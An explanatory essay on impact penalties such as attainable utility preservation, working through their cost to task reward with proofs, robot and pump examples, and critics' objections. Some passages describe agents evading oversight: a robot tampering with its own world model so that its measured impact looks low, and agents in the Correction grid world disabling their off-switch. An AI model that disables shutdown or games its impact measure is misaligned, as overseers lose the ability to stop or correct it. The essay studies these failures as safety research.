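# Do impact penalties make AI agents worse at their main task?

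## What an impact penalty is and how its cost is measured

An impact penalty is a term that designers subtract from an AI agent's reward when the agent's actions change the world, or the agent's own power over the world, more than doing nothing would. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. The penalty guards against side effects the designers forgot to rule out. Someone who rewards a factory robot for assembling widgets may not think to mention the paint, the conveyor belt or the workers nearby, so the robot has no reason to avoid knocking over the paint if that saves half a second. Nobody can list all such accidents in advance, so the penalty applies to impact in general. Researchers disagree about how much it hurts performance on the main task, since a robot that avoids disturbing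 things may also assemble fewer widgets.

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, wrote the idea in its general form:

U = u − μR

Here u defines the AI's task, R measures its impact, and μ sets how heavily impact counts against the task. (R is the penalty here, but in most later work and everything below, R is the reward on the main task.) They wanted u to have an upper bound that the AI could get close to fairly easily. Without a bound, the AI could accept any amount of impact in exchange for a large enough gain on the task. They also wrote that once low impact is defined, the next challenge is to make sure that the impact is not *too* low for the AI to do useful work.

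### The terms

A handful of terms from reinforcement learning carry most of the argument.

- The agent is the system that chooses what to do, such as the factory robot's controller.
- A state, s, is the situation at one moment: where the robot, the widgets and the paint are.
- An action, a, is one of the moves open to the agent in that state. One of these moves is the no-op, the action of doing nothing.
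- The stated reward, R(s, a), is the number that the designers' reward function assigns to taking action a in state s.
- The discount rate, γ, lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks later rewards. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 if it comes one step later and as 0.81 if it comes two steps later.
- A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. The optimal policy collects the most discounted reward possible, while a learned policy is whatever rule training actually produces, and it usually falls short of the optimum.
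- V(s), the value of a state, is the total discounted reward that an agent following a given policy expects from that state onwards. Under the optimal policy, this total is the attainable utility of the goal.
- Q(s, a), the value of an action, is the total the agent can expect if it takes action a first and then follows the policy.

### The AUP formula

The penalty at the centre of the dispute is attainable utility preservation, or AUP. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced it. The designers supply some auxiliary goals, which are extra reward functions that need have nothing to do with the task and that a computer can generate at random. The agent earns nothing by pursuing them. It only estimates how well it *could* do at each one, and pays whenever an action shifts that estimate. In the version that Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding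 Side Effects in Complex Environments*, used, the agent's reward becomes:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × average over i of |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, no-op)|

Q_i is the value of an action for auxiliary goal i, and λ is the penalty strength. The formula uses the optimal Q_i, which is unknown in practice, so the experimenters train a network to estimate it.

Suppose the robot can finish a widget now for a stated reward of 1, and there is one auxiliary goal. The robot could still collect 6 on that goal after finishing the widget, compared with 10 after a no-op, a difference of 4. At λ = 0.1 the penalty is 0.4 and the robot nets 0.6, which is more than the 0 it gets for doing nothing. At λ = 0.5 the penalty is 2 and the robot nets −1, so it does better to leave the widget unfinished. The break-even point is λ = 0.25. A second auxiliary goal that the action did not affect would halve the average difference,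 and the robot would then be indifferent at λ = 0.5. These calculations cover only one step. An agent that looks ahead adds up R_AUP over its whole future, so it will accept −1 now if enough net reward follows.

The 2019 version also divides the penalty by the total value of the auxiliary goals after the no-op, so that the arbitrary size of the randomly generated rewards doesn't affect it. In the widget example, this reduces the difference of 4 to 0.4, and λ would have to exceed 2.5 before finishing the widget stopped being worthwhile. Values of λ are therefore on different scales in different papers, and the default of 0.67 in the 2019 experiments can't be compared directly with the default of 0.1 in the 2020 ones.

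In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) hopes that an agent that stays able to pursue random goals will also stay able to pursue the correct one. For example, a broken conveyor belt gets in the way of nearly every goal that involves a factory, including the one the designers failed to write down. This assumes that attainable utilities rise and fall together across goals, and there is some evidence that they do. In the small grid worlds of the 2019 paper, Turner and colleagues found that five random goals were enough, whereas an enormous number would have been needed if attainable utilities were unrelated.

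### Compared with what?

Every measure of impact needs a baseline, which describes how things would otherwise have gone. Armstrong and Levinstein compared the world with one in which the AI never successfully switched on. Turner and colleagues describe a case where this baseline fails. A robot earns reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt that is carrying it to destruction. Without the robot the vase would have broken, so it counts as impact for as long as it is intact. The robot's best plan is therefore to rescue the vase, collect the reward and put the vase back on the belt. Using the starting state as the baseline also causes problems, because the agent is then penalized for changes it didn't cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands.

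AUP instead compares each action with doing nothing at that step. The agent is penalized only once for rescuing the vase, and doing nothing always has a penalty of zero. AUP still has two weaknesses.

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) points out that doing nothing is sometimes dangerous. For an agent driving a car, the "least disruptive" action by this measure is to take its hands off the wheel. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) extends the objection to any task in which a sudden interruption does harm.

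The other weakness is that a one-step comparison can miss delayed effects. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays switched on, and the agent will shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. With γ at 0.996, disabling the switch immediately has a value of 250 for that goal. Waiting one step has a value of 249, because the agent can still disable the switch on the next step. The penalty is therefore only 1, even though disabling the switch lets the agent run indefinitely instead of shutting down. The 2019 paper addresses this by comparing acting and then waiting several steps with waiting the whole time, which requires a model that can predict those steps.

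### Why gains count as well as losses

The vertical bars in the formula mean that it penalizes the agent when an auxiliary goal becomes easier, as well as when one becomes harder. Some gains in ability are welcome, but a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage the agent from avoiding shutdown to escape correction. An agent that avoids shutdown loses none of its abilities, and it gains all of them compared with an agent that has shut down.

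A more general worry about power underlies this. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They measure it as average attainable utility over many reward functions, leaving out the reward for the current state and rescaling for the discount rate. If rewards are drawn at random between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2. A state where the agent can either stay for good or move next door and stay there has a power of 2/3, because the agent can pick the better of two draws. They proved that in environments with certain symmetries, which are common wherever an agent can shut down or break, keeping options open is optimal for most reward functions. The proof covers optimal policies, but Turner later extended the result to a wide range of other decision-making procedures.

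An AUP penalty on random goals detects such shifts. If an action raises average attainable utility, the average absolute change must be at least as large as that increase. A large gain in power therefore brings a large penalty, provided the auxiliary goals are a fair sample and the estimates of their values are sound.

### Two penalties under one name

AUP covers two different penalties, and arguments about one often get applied to the other. The auxiliary-goal penalty is the one described so far. The own-goal penalty drops the auxiliary goals and puts the agent's own task reward in their place, so that the agent pays for becoming more able to do its task. The reasoning is that an agent seeks power mainly to serve its own goal, and a clever one might find a way to do so that leaves every auxiliary goal untouched. (Later revisions of the own-goal penalty ignore the reward of the current step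 and charge only for increases.)

Suppose the robot spends one step fetching a better screwdriver. It earns nothing on that step, and its ability to pursue a random auxiliary goal stays at 10, but the number of widgets it can expect to make from then on rises from 10 to 14. The auxiliary-goal penalty is zero, but the own-goal penalty is 4λ, which penalizes the robot for preparing to do its job well. A finding that one penalty barely reduces performance on the main task therefore does not show that the same is true of the other. The 2020 experiments of Turner and colleagues, which provide the most detailed figures on reward under AUP, tested only the auxiliary-goal penalty.

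### What counts as the cost

The cost of an impact penalty is the stated reward that the agent forgoes because of it. To measure it, an experimenter runs the same agent with and without the penalty and compares what each earns on the task:

cost = 1 − (stated reward with the penalty ÷ stated reward without it)

If the unpenalised agent earns 100 and the penalised one earns 90, the cost is 10%. If the penalised one earns 105, the cost is negative.

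The comparison has to use R, not R_AUP. In the widget case at λ = 0.1, the robot nets only 0.6 after the penalty, but it still finishes the widget and earns the full stated reward of 1, so the penalty has no cost on that step. At λ = 0.5, a robot that considers only the current step stands idle and loses the entire reward. A penalty has a cost only where it changes the agent's behavior, and that behavior depends on whether the agent follows an optimal policy or a learned one.

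Wainwright and Eckersley's SafeLife benchmark suits this kind of measurement because it scores the task and the damage separately. The agent moves around a grid of living and dead cells that evolve by the rules of Conway's Game of Life. It gains three points for each live cell it adds to a blue target area and one point for each red cell it removes. The grid also contains fragile green patterns, which the reward function ignores. A second score measures how far the green cells have ended up from where they would have been without the agent. In their 2020 paper, Turner and colleagues trained agents on SafeLife tasks with and without AUP, using the same learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), and the same total number of training steps within each task. On most tasks, the AUP agents spent the first 1.1 million steps learning the auxiliary goal, before training on the penalised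 reward.

Not every published figure isolates the penalty's effect on the main task. The 2019 paper scored agents by adding the reward of 1 for finishing the task to a hidden penalty of −2 for causing the side effect. An agent that does nothing therefore scores 0, which is higher than the −1 for an agent that finishes the task but causes the side effect. This score is closer to the intended reward, which would capture everything the designers want, but it combines task performance with side effects. Computing time is a separate measure. A SafeLife trial took 8 GPU-hours with AUP and 6 without.

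A developer choosing between systems will also ask how the penalised agent compares with its competitors. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, defines performance competitiveness as how well a system does the relevant tasks compared with competing systems, and separates it from how much the system costs to build or run and how soon it can be ready. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, asks whether the finished system would fill the roles that people want advanced AI to fill. An AI that does nothing would be safe but would fail this test. How much reward an agent gives up does not determine how it compares with its rivals, since an agent that gives up 10% may still outperform them all and one that gives up nothing may have been mediocre to begin with.

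There are three main views of how an impact penalty affects an agent's reward on its main task. Turner and colleagues attribute to Wainwright and Eckersley the speculation that an agent which must avoid side effects is bound to earn less reward. Turner and colleagues reply that this may be true of optimal policies, but that trained agents need not lose any reward. Critics of the own-goal penalty hold that it punishes planning ahead, since an agent penalized for every increase in what it could earn later has reason to take only the rewards within immediate reach.

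## The view that a restrained agent must earn less

One of Turner's readers claimed that impact measures always lead to a trade-off between safety and performance competitiveness. Turner agreed only for optimal policies. Wainwright and Eckersley held a similar view and had some experimental evidence for it. They trained SafeLife agents under a crude penalty, which subtracted λ from the reward for each cell that differed from its starting state, and reported that it "almost always reduces agent performance". That result covers one penalty and one learning algorithm, so it can't show that a trade-off is unavoidable.

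The general mathematical argument is that an agent maximising only widgets already picks the plan that makes the most. A penalty that moves it to a different plan therefore can't increase the number of widgets it makes. A slightly longer argument shows that an optimal agent never earns more reward under a heavier penalty than under a lighter one.

### The proof

Write J(π) for the stated reward that policy π can expect over its whole run, counting later rewards at a discount. Write C(π) for the total penalty it can expect over the same run, before multiplying by λ. The penalised agent maximises

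J(π) − λC(π)

*IncentRL* (2026) splits an agent's return in the same way for a different penalty, on outcomes that depart from a preferred distribution. The split works for AUP because the penalty on each step depends only on the state and the action. Q_i is the *optimal* value for auxiliary goal i, so it doesn't depend on the agent's policy. The own-goal penalty uses the optimal value of the task reward, which doesn't depend on the policy either, so the proof covers it too.

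The first step compares an agent that has a penalty with one that has none. Let π₀ be the policy that maximises J, and let π_λ be the policy that maximises J − λC. No policy has a higher J than π₀, so J(π_λ) ≤ J(π₀). This requires only that both agents choose from the same set of policies, and it would hold however the second agent made its choice.

The second step compares two penalty strengths, a lower one, λ₁, and a higher one, λ₂. Let π₁ and π₂ be the optimal policies at each. Since π₁ is optimal at λ₁, it does at least as well there as π₂ would, and the reverse holds at λ₂:

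J(π₁) − λ₁C(π₁) ≥ J(π₂) − λ₁C(π₂)

J(π₂) − λ₂C(π₂) ≥ J(π₁) − λ₂C(π₁)

Adding the two inequalities cancels every J and leaves

(λ₂ − λ₁)(C(π₁) − C(π₂)) ≥ 0

Because λ₂ is larger than λ₁, C(π₁) must be at least as large as C(π₂). In other words, impact never rises as the penalty gets stronger. Rearranging the first inequality then gives

J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≥ λ₁(C(π₁) − C(π₂)) ≥ 0

so the stated reward never rises either. Mathematicians call this an exchange argument, because it tries out each policy in the other's place.

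The result is much older than AUP. *Penalty Methods* (Venkatraman and Lakshmanan, 2013), a set of lecture notes on optimisation, proves it for minimisation problems, where the signs are reversed. The result doesn't require smooth functions or any special structure in the set of policies.

The same inequalities also limit how much reward the agent loses. Rearranging the second one shows that the agent gives up at most λ₂ of reward for each unit of impact it avoids. A policy with no impact keeps its full reward at every penalty strength, so an optimal agent never earns less than the best such policy. Under AUP, standing idle has no impact, so an optimal agent always earns at least as much stated reward as an idle one.

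An optimal penalised agent gives up reward only to reduce its impact. If another policy earned more without causing more impact, it would also score higher on J − λC, and the agent would have chosen it. *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources* describes the method as "fail-safe" because, by the same argument, any solution it finds is the best one within the corresponding limit. Naiff and Goel compare the choice to an investor's trade-off between risk and return, and suggest that an agent should stay on the "efficient frontier", where it can't get more value without more impact. An optimal penalised agent is always on that frontier, although some plans on it may not be optimal at any value of λ.

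### A robot with three plans

Suppose the factory robot has three plans for its shift, and each widget earns a reward of 1. It can stand idle, for a reward of 0 and an impact of 0. The modest plan is to work at its own bench, for a reward of 6 and an impact of 1. The drastic plan is to clear away the neighbouring benches to make room, for a reward of 10 and an impact of 5. After the penalty, the three plans are worth 0, 6 − λ and 10 − 5λ.

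| λ | Nothing | Modest | Drastic | Robot's choice | Stated reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 10 | Drastic | 10 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 5.5 | 7.5 | Drastic | 10 | 0% |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | Modest | 6 | 40% |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | −15 | Modest | 6 | 40% |
| 7 | 0 | −1 | −25 | Nothing | 0 | 100% |

The drastic and modest plans tie at λ = 1, where 10 − 5λ = 6 − λ. Above that, the robot works at its own bench and makes 6 widgets instead of 10. The modest plan ties with doing nothing at λ = 6, and above that the robot makes no widgets. Between these two points, changing λ does not change the stated reward.

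The order in which the robot switches plans depends on how much reward each plan adds per unit of extra impact. Moving from idleness to the modest plan adds 6 widgets for 1 unit of impact. Moving from the modest plan to the drastic one adds 4 more widgets for 4 more units, or 1 widget per unit. As λ rises, the robot therefore gives up the drastic plan before the modest one.

These values of λ depend on the units of the reward. As *IncentRL* notes, multiplying the reward and the penalty strength by the same number leaves the best policies unchanged. If each widget earned 10 instead of 1, the robot would switch at λ = 10 and λ = 60.

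Errors in measuring impact have a similar effect. Naiff and Goel think it is safer to overestimate impact than to underestimate it, and they accept that this will restrict the agent more than necessary. Doubling every impact estimate is the same as doubling λ. A robot that follows the modest plan at λ = 4 would then behave as if λ were 8 and do nothing.

The proof gives the direction of the effect but not its size, which may be small. Suppose the robot can instead vary its speed, x, between 0 and 10, with an impact of x and a reward of 10 − (10 − x)²/10. With no penalty, it runs at full speed and earns 10. With a penalty, its best speed is 10 − 5λ, as long as λ is no more than 2. At λ = 0.1 it slows to 9.5, which cuts its impact by 5% and its reward by only 0.25%. At λ = 1 it halves its impact and loses a quarter of its reward. The first reductions in impact lose little reward because the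 last bit of speed adds very little.

### Why Turner's inequality is not enough

Turner has pointed out a related inequality, which is easy to mistake for the proof. For every state s,

V_R(s) ≥ V_R_AUP(s)

where each V is the value under the optimal policy for that reward. Since R_AUP is R minus a penalty that is never negative, the most R_AUP an agent can collect is never more than the most R it can collect. Turner used this in arguing for the own-goal penalty: if the agent can't become much better at collecting R, then its ability to collect R_AUP can't grow beyond that limit either.

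But these two values can differ even when the penalty doesn't make the agent worse at its main task. At λ = 0.5, the robot with three plans has a penalised value of 7.5, but it still makes all 10 widgets.

The inequality also doesn't show that the stated reward falls as λ rises. Suppose the robot followed the modest plan at λ = 2, for a net value of 4, and returned to the drastic plan at λ = 3, for a net value of −5. Both net values are below 10, as the inequality requires, yet the stated reward rises from 6 to 10. The exchange argument rules this out for an optimal agent. At λ = 3 the modest plan would still have a net value of 3, so the robot would have no reason to switch.

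### When the cost is zero

The proof shows that a penalty can't increase the stated reward an optimal agent earns, but the agent may lose none. It loses none if every less intrusive plan would give up more than λ of reward for each unit of impact avoided. If the smallest such loss is exactly λ per unit, the agent is indifferent and may switch. In the example, switching from the drastic plan to the modest one gives up 1 unit of reward per unit of impact avoided, and switching to idleness gives up 2, so the penalty doesn't reduce the agent's reward when λ is below 1.

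An impact penalty doesn't reduce the agent's task reward, however large λ becomes, if the plan that earns the most reward is also the least intrusive one available. No other plan would lower the penalty, so the agent has no reason to switch. Wainwright and Eckersley say that an optimal policy in SafeLife will sometimes avoid disruption without a penalty, but that this is "far from typical". For example, the shortest path to the exit may go through a fragile pattern.

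Ties are the other favourable case. If two routes to the widget parts are equally fast and only one passes the paint, an agent with no penalty may take either. Any positive λ makes it choose the route away from the paint, with no loss of reward. If an optimal agent has a single best plan, the penalty can reduce its impact only by making it switch to a plan that earns less.

A penalty can also reduce reward very little because the agent evades it. Naiff and Goel observe that an agent that measures impact using its own model of the world has an incentive to alter the model so that its impact looks low. Suppose the robot can clear the benches and tamper with its model, for a reward of 9.9 and a measured impact of 0. It will prefer this to the ordinary drastic plan at any λ above 0.02, and no increase in λ will make it stop. The proof still holds, since both the stated reward and the *measured*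 impact have fallen, but the robot still clears the benches and loses only 1% of its reward.

### What the proof assumes

Both inequalities in the exchange argument assume the agent is optimal, and small departures from optimality can reverse the result. At λ = 0.9, the drastic plan is worth 5.5 and the modest plan 5.1. At λ = 1.1, the drastic plan is worth 4.5 and the modest plan 4.9. If training produced the modest plan at λ = 0.9 and the drastic one at λ = 1.1, each agent would be only 0.4 short of its optimum, yet the stated reward would rise from 6 to 10 as the penalty got stronger.

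The comparison with an unpenalised agent is more robust. If that agent falls short of the best possible stated reward by some amount, a penalised agent can beat it by at most that amount. Turner and colleagues report that AUP agents earned 111% of the unpenalised agents' reward on one SafeLife task, so the unpenalised agents were earning no more than about 90% of what was available. This result is consistent with the proof, but the proof can't be used to predict what a penalty will do to an agent with that much room to improve. Trained agents can also lose more reward than the trade-off requires. On a SafeLife navigation task, Wainwright and Eckersley found that even fairly mild penalties almost completely prevented agents from finding the exit, without making them any safer.

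The exchange argument also assumes that C is the same function at both penalty strengths. If an experimenter draws a new random auxiliary goal for each value of λ, the penalties differ, and the stated reward could rise with λ even if every agent were optimal. The first step of the proof still holds, because it doesn't depend on what the penalty measures.

λ also changed during training in the SafeLife experiments. Turner and colleagues increased it steadily from 0.001 to 0.1 over the last 3.9 million steps of their default training run, and Wainwright and Eckersley phased in their penalty gradually. If the agent ends up optimal, only the final value of λ matters. Otherwise, its policy may depend on the whole schedule, because the agent can learn much of the task while the penalty is still weak.

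The proof also applies only to the stated reward. If clearing away the benches does more harm than four extra widgets are worth, the robot that switches to the modest plan earns less stated reward but more intended reward.

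## The view that the penalty punishes planning ahead

The proof in the previous section shows that an own-goal penalty can't raise the stated reward of an optimal agent, but it doesn't show which tasks the penalty hurts most. Critics of this penalty expect large losses when the reward comes only after several steps of preparation, because the agent is penalized for each step. Their argument is about optimal agents, and it is much weaker against a penalty on auxiliary goals.

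A small example is enough to test the claim. Suppose the factory robot can stamp a washer in one step, which earns a reward of 1 and leaves its bench unchanged. It can also build a pump in three steps. The first two earn nothing, the third earns 5, and the bench then returns to its starting condition. Doing nothing earns no reward and changes nothing. The discount rate is 0.9.

Stamping washers forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. A pump is worth 0.81 × 5 = 4.05 when the robot starts it, and an endless series of pumps is worth 4.05 ÷ (1 − 0.729) = 14.9. A robot with no penalty therefore builds pumps. Its attainable utility rises as it works on each pump, from 14.9 at the start to 16.6 after one step and 18.5 after two, because the reward of 5 is getting closer.

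### How Turner arrived at equation 5

Turner set out the own-goal penalty in 2020 as a series of corrections to the auxiliary-goal formula. In the formulas below, V(s) and Q(s, a) refer to the agent's own task and assume optimal behaviour. V_next(a) is the attainable utility the agent can expect after taking action a, so Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γV_next(a).

The starting point, equation 1, is the auxiliary-goal penalty with a single auxiliary goal:

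penalty = λ × |Q_aux(s, a) − Q_aux(s, no-op)| ÷ Q_aux(s, no-op)

Equation 2 puts the agent's own task in place of the auxiliary goal, so that the agent can't become better at its task without changing the quantity that the penalty measures:

penalty = λ × |Q(s, a) − Q(s, no-op)| ÷ Q(s, no-op)

This has an odd consequence for washers. Stamping one leaves the robot no more capable than before, but the action has a value of 14.45, compared with 13.45 for doing nothing, because it earns a reward of 1. The robot pays 0.07λ for having earned it. Turner wanted to charge for gains in power and not for every reward the agent collects, so equation 3 leaves out the reward of the current step:

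penalty = λ × |V_next(a) − V_next(no-op)| ÷ Q(s, no-op)

Washers are now free. The first step of a pump costs 0.12λ, because it raises attainable utility by 1.66 and the denominator is 13.45.

Hubinger pointed out that this change removes the penalty for any reward the agent can take in a single step, so the penalty is safe only if greedy pursuit of R is safe. If the robot could clear away the neighbouring benches in one step, immediately receive a reward of 10 for it and be no better placed afterwards, equation 3 would give no penalty.

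Equation 4 changes the denominator. Turner thought that an agent might go from half of its maximum possible reward to 90% just by being more useful to its designers, whereas going from 90% to 99% would probably mean taking power away from people. Equation 3 has this the wrong way round, since its denominator grows as the agent becomes more powerful and the penalty shrinks. The one-step comparison also still misses delayed effects. If the designers plan to switch the agent off in five minutes, the difference in equation 3 is close to zero when the agent prevents it. Turner's answer was to divide by the disadvantage of inaction, meaning how much worse it is to wait one step than to act optimally:

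penalty = λ × |V_next(a) − V_next(no-op)| ÷ (V(s) − Q(s, no-op))

When the stakes of a single step are small, the denominator is also small, so the penalty stays large. If waiting is already optimal, the denominator is zero, and Turner has the agent wait. The penalty is largest when the agent follows its optimal policy closely. An unrewarded action that achieves half the best possible increase is penalized half as much, although a slower route to the same end may take more steps.

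The last change deals with losses. In the auxiliary-goal version, charging for losses protects abilities that the designers may need later. Turner saw no such reason to charge the agent for becoming worse at its own task. Cautious plans often do lower its attainable utility, and so does using up a one-off opportunity for reward. Under equation 4 the robot pays 1.9λ for *finishing* a pump, because its attainable utility drops from 18.5 back to 14.9. Equation 5 charges only for increases:

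penalty = λ × max(V_next(a) − V_next(no-op), 0) ÷ (V(s) − Q(s, no-op))

Turner thought this would take fairly little compute, since the agent only has to predict attainable utility for one goal. The table shows the penalty under each version for one pump and for three washers, which take the same time. Later penalties are discounted like later rewards.

| Equation | What changed | Penalty on one pump | Penalty on three washers | Robot stops building pumps at |
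|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Own goal replaces the auxiliary goal | 0.30λ | 0.20λ | λ = 13.5 |
| 3 | Ignores the current reward | 0.41λ | 0 | λ = 3.3 |
| 4 | Divides by the disadvantage of inaction | 3.65λ | 0 | λ = 0.37 |
| 5 | Charges only for increases | 2.11λ | 0 | λ = 0.63 |

Under equation 2, the penalty reduces the reward from pumps and washers by the same proportion, so the robot keeps building pumps until λ is high enough to make it stop working altogether. Equation 3 introduces the bias against planning because it exempts immediate reward and applies the whole penalty to preparation. The new denominator in equation 4 then makes the penalty nine times larger. In this example, that factor is γ ÷ (1 − γ), so it would be 99 at a discount rate of 0.99. Equation 5 reverses some of the increase, but the robot still stops building pumps at about a fifth of the penalty strength needed to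 stop it under equation 3.

### The objection

A reader of Turner's proposal asked whether measuring the agent's own goal greatly reduced performance. Suppose one action earns 1 and leaves the state unchanged, while a sequence of n actions earns nothing until the last step, which earns m, where m is larger than n. The reader thought an agent under equation 1 might follow the sequence, while an agent under equation 5 would keep repeating the single action. This could happen even if the sequence was useful only for the task and gathered few resources. Designers presumably want an agent to plan ahead in such cases.

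The algebra bears the reader out. Suppose a is the best available action and earns the same immediate reward as waiting, as each preparatory step on a pump does. The immediate rewards then cancel in the denominator of equation 5:

V(s) − Q(s, no-op) = γ × (V_next(a) − V_next(no-op))

The numerator is the same difference without the γ, so the penalty comes to λ/γ. The size of the gain has dropped out. At a discount rate of 0.9, every unrewarded step of the best plan costs λ/0.9, or 1.11λ, whether it improves the agent's prospects by 1% or triples them. (Turner described the penalty as generally no more than λ, which is nearly right when γ is close to 1.)

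The first step of a pump costs 1.11λ and the second costs the same one step later, which counts as λ. The third step lowers attainable utility, so it is free. A pump therefore nets

4.05 − 2.11λ

while three washers net 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 at any penalty strength. At λ = 0.5 the pump nets 2.99 and the robot still builds it. At λ = 0.7 the pump nets only 2.57, so the robot stamps washers instead. The two are equal at λ = 0.63. Above that point the robot's total stated reward falls from 14.9 to 10, a cost of 33%, and nobody is any safer for it, since a half-built pump was never a threat to anyone.

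For a cycle of n steps that pays m at the end, the net reward from one cycle is

γⁿ⁻¹m − (λ/γ)(1 + γ + … + γⁿ⁻²)

and repeating the small reward for the same time earns 1 + γ + … + γⁿ⁻¹. The bracket in the first expression has one term for each unrewarded step, so longer preparation costs more. This assumes that the cycle is the best plan without a penalty, which takes more than m > n once later rewards count for less. A three-step plan has to pay at least 3.35 at a discount rate of 0.9.

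But the penalty is a fixed amount, so the agent will still choose a plan with a large enough reward. At λ = 0.5, the reward needed rises from 3.35 to 4.65 for a three-step plan (39%) and from 16.8 to 25.6 for a ten-step plan (52%). The increase never exceeds 56% for plans of this kind, however long they are. The agent can therefore still plan ahead, but it gives up plans that were only moderately better than the quick reward.

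This problem is worse when rewards are small, because the penalty doesn't shrink with them. Turner suggested keeping rewards between 0 and 1. If a pump earns a reward of 1 and a washer 0.2, the robot makes the same choices as before when there is no penalty, but it now stops choosing pumps at λ = 0.13.

### Can a different denominator fix it?

Since the fixed penalty comes from the denominator, an obvious remedy is to divide by a constant instead. One of Turner's critics worked out the consequences for a predictable world in which reward depends only on the state and doing nothing leaves the state unchanged. As long as the agent's actions never leave it worse off than waiting would, the penalty then in effect punishes the agent for being in good states, in proportion to how good they are for its task.

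With a denominator of 1, the penalty on a pump is 3.32λ and the robot switches to washers at λ = 0.40. Raising the reward for a pump now also raises the penalty. Above λ = 1.22, no reward is large enough to make the robot build one. Equation 5 is more lenient in this respect, since a pump with a reward of 6 is still worth building at λ = 1.

The same critic concluded that equation 5 makes the total penalty on an optimal policy infinite whenever reward depends only on the state and there is always something better to do than wait. This overstates the problem because the critic added up the penalties without discounting them. With discounting, a penalty of λ/γ on every step adds up to λ ÷ (γ(1 − γ)), or 11.1λ when γ is 0.9. If rewards can't exceed 1 per step, the total discounted reward is at most 10, so the optimal policy is worse than doing nothing once λ passes 0.9. The critic was therefore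 right that a finite λ can rule out the optimal policy on any task, whether or not that policy gathers power.

### The paperclip version

Another reader raised a similar objection with Turner in January 2021. Suppose an AI earns reward for making paperclips, but on the next step it can only start moving its arm towards some wire. That movement earns no reward, and it makes the AI better able to produce paperclips, so the reader expected the AI to keep its impact low and do nothing. The reader added that hardly any real goal can be achieved in a single action.

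Turner replied that this didn't follow. An optimal agent maximises the discounted sum of its rewards, so it may accept a reward of 0 now if the next step pays enough. The pump example confirms this for any λ below 0.63. But the reply is weaker when the delay is longer. With a discount rate of 0.996, a single reward of 1 on the hundredth step is worth 0.67 at the start, while the penalties add up to 82λ. The agent will pursue the reward only if λ is below about 0.008, and above that it does what the reader predicted.

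The reader also considered rewarding the robot for intermediate steps, such as moving its arm towards the wire. Researchers call this reward shaping, and it gets round equation 5. If the robot earned 1.49 on each of the three steps of a pump, the total would still be worth 4.05, but its attainable utility would stay at 14.9 throughout and it would pay no penalty. Changing when the reward arrives can therefore remove the penalty on a plan, even though the total reward, the robot's movements and the powers it ends up with are the same.

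But designers can only reward steps they already know are useful. An AI might think of a new kind of paperclip machine that takes many steps to build, and nobody would know to reward the early ones. The reader concluded that such an agent would mostly do whatever a person would have thought best, and asked how it could ever be superhuman. Turner didn't find the comparison to imitating people helpful, but he accepted much of the rest. He agreed that the AI might incur a heavy penalty in the paperclip case. He also conceded that equation 5 penalises an agent for moving towards its objective, which he called weird and gave as one reason he was dissatisfied with the equation.

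The concession applies to the formula but not to its aim. Turner meant the agent to carry out plans with the resources it already had and to be penalised heavily for acquiring more. He still thought there might be a good way to penalise an agent for becoming more able to pursue its own goal, though it is disputed whether that idea has a clear meaning. Equation 5 can't make the distinction he wanted, because fetching a component and taking over a rival's factory both raise the agent's attainable utility for its task.

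### The same plan under an auxiliary-goal penalty

Equation 1 gives a different result for the pump. Suppose the auxiliary goal is to keep the factory floor clean, and building a pump makes that neither easier nor harder. Q_aux is then the same for each of the plan's three steps as for doing nothing, so the penalty is always zero. The pump nets 4.05 at every value of λ, so the robot never switches to washers.

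Randomly generated goals are usually more sensitive to what an agent does. In Turner and colleagues' grid worlds, each auxiliary goal gave every state its own random reward, so almost any move brought the agent closer to some rewards and further from others. When they set a low discount rate, the agent received a substantial penalty just for moving, because its prospects then depended mainly on its immediate surroundings. At rates close to 1, a single move matters much less. If each step of the pump changed the auxiliary value by 2% and stamping a washer didn't change it at all, the penalty for the whole pump would be 0.05λ, and λ would have to reach about 25 before the robot preferred washers.

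An auxiliary-goal penalty can instead fall on the end of a plan. In most of these grid worlds, reaching the goal square ended the episode, so the agent could earn nothing more on any auxiliary goal. The scaled penalty on that step is the full λ, which leaves a net reward of 1 − λ, so an agent with λ above 1 never finishes the level. This penalty does hurt performance on the main task, but it applies only once, however long the route. Equation 5 instead penalizes each step of the approach and adds no penalty for finishing.

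### The off-switch test

Turner reported one test of equation 5, in a grid world called Correction from the 2019 paper. The agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square, but an off-switch ends the episode before it can get there unless it disables the switch within two steps. Ideally, the agent leaves the switch alone and earns nothing. The level has only about 19 states, according to *Attainable Utility Preservation*.

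Under the earlier auxiliary-goal formula, the agent disabled the off-switch and went on to the goal whenever λ was 1 or less. The one-step comparison put almost no penalty on disabling the switch, so the only large penalty came from finishing the level. That left a net reward of 1 − λ, which is worth having up to λ = 1. Under equation 5, the agent disabled the switch only when λ was 0.125 or less, so designers could use a penalty one eighth as strong and still switch the agent off.

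But the agent stops because of the penalty that the critics object to. Turner noted that under equation 5 the agent incurs no penalty for completing the level, only for following the optimal policy before it gets there. By the algebra above, each ordinary step towards the goal incurs a penalty of λ/γ, the same as disabling the off-switch. If the route had eight such steps and the discount rate was 0.996, as in the 2019 experiments, the agent would give up at a λ of about 0.12, close to the figure Turner reported. With sixteen steps it would give up at about 0.06, even though the off-switch would be no more important than before.

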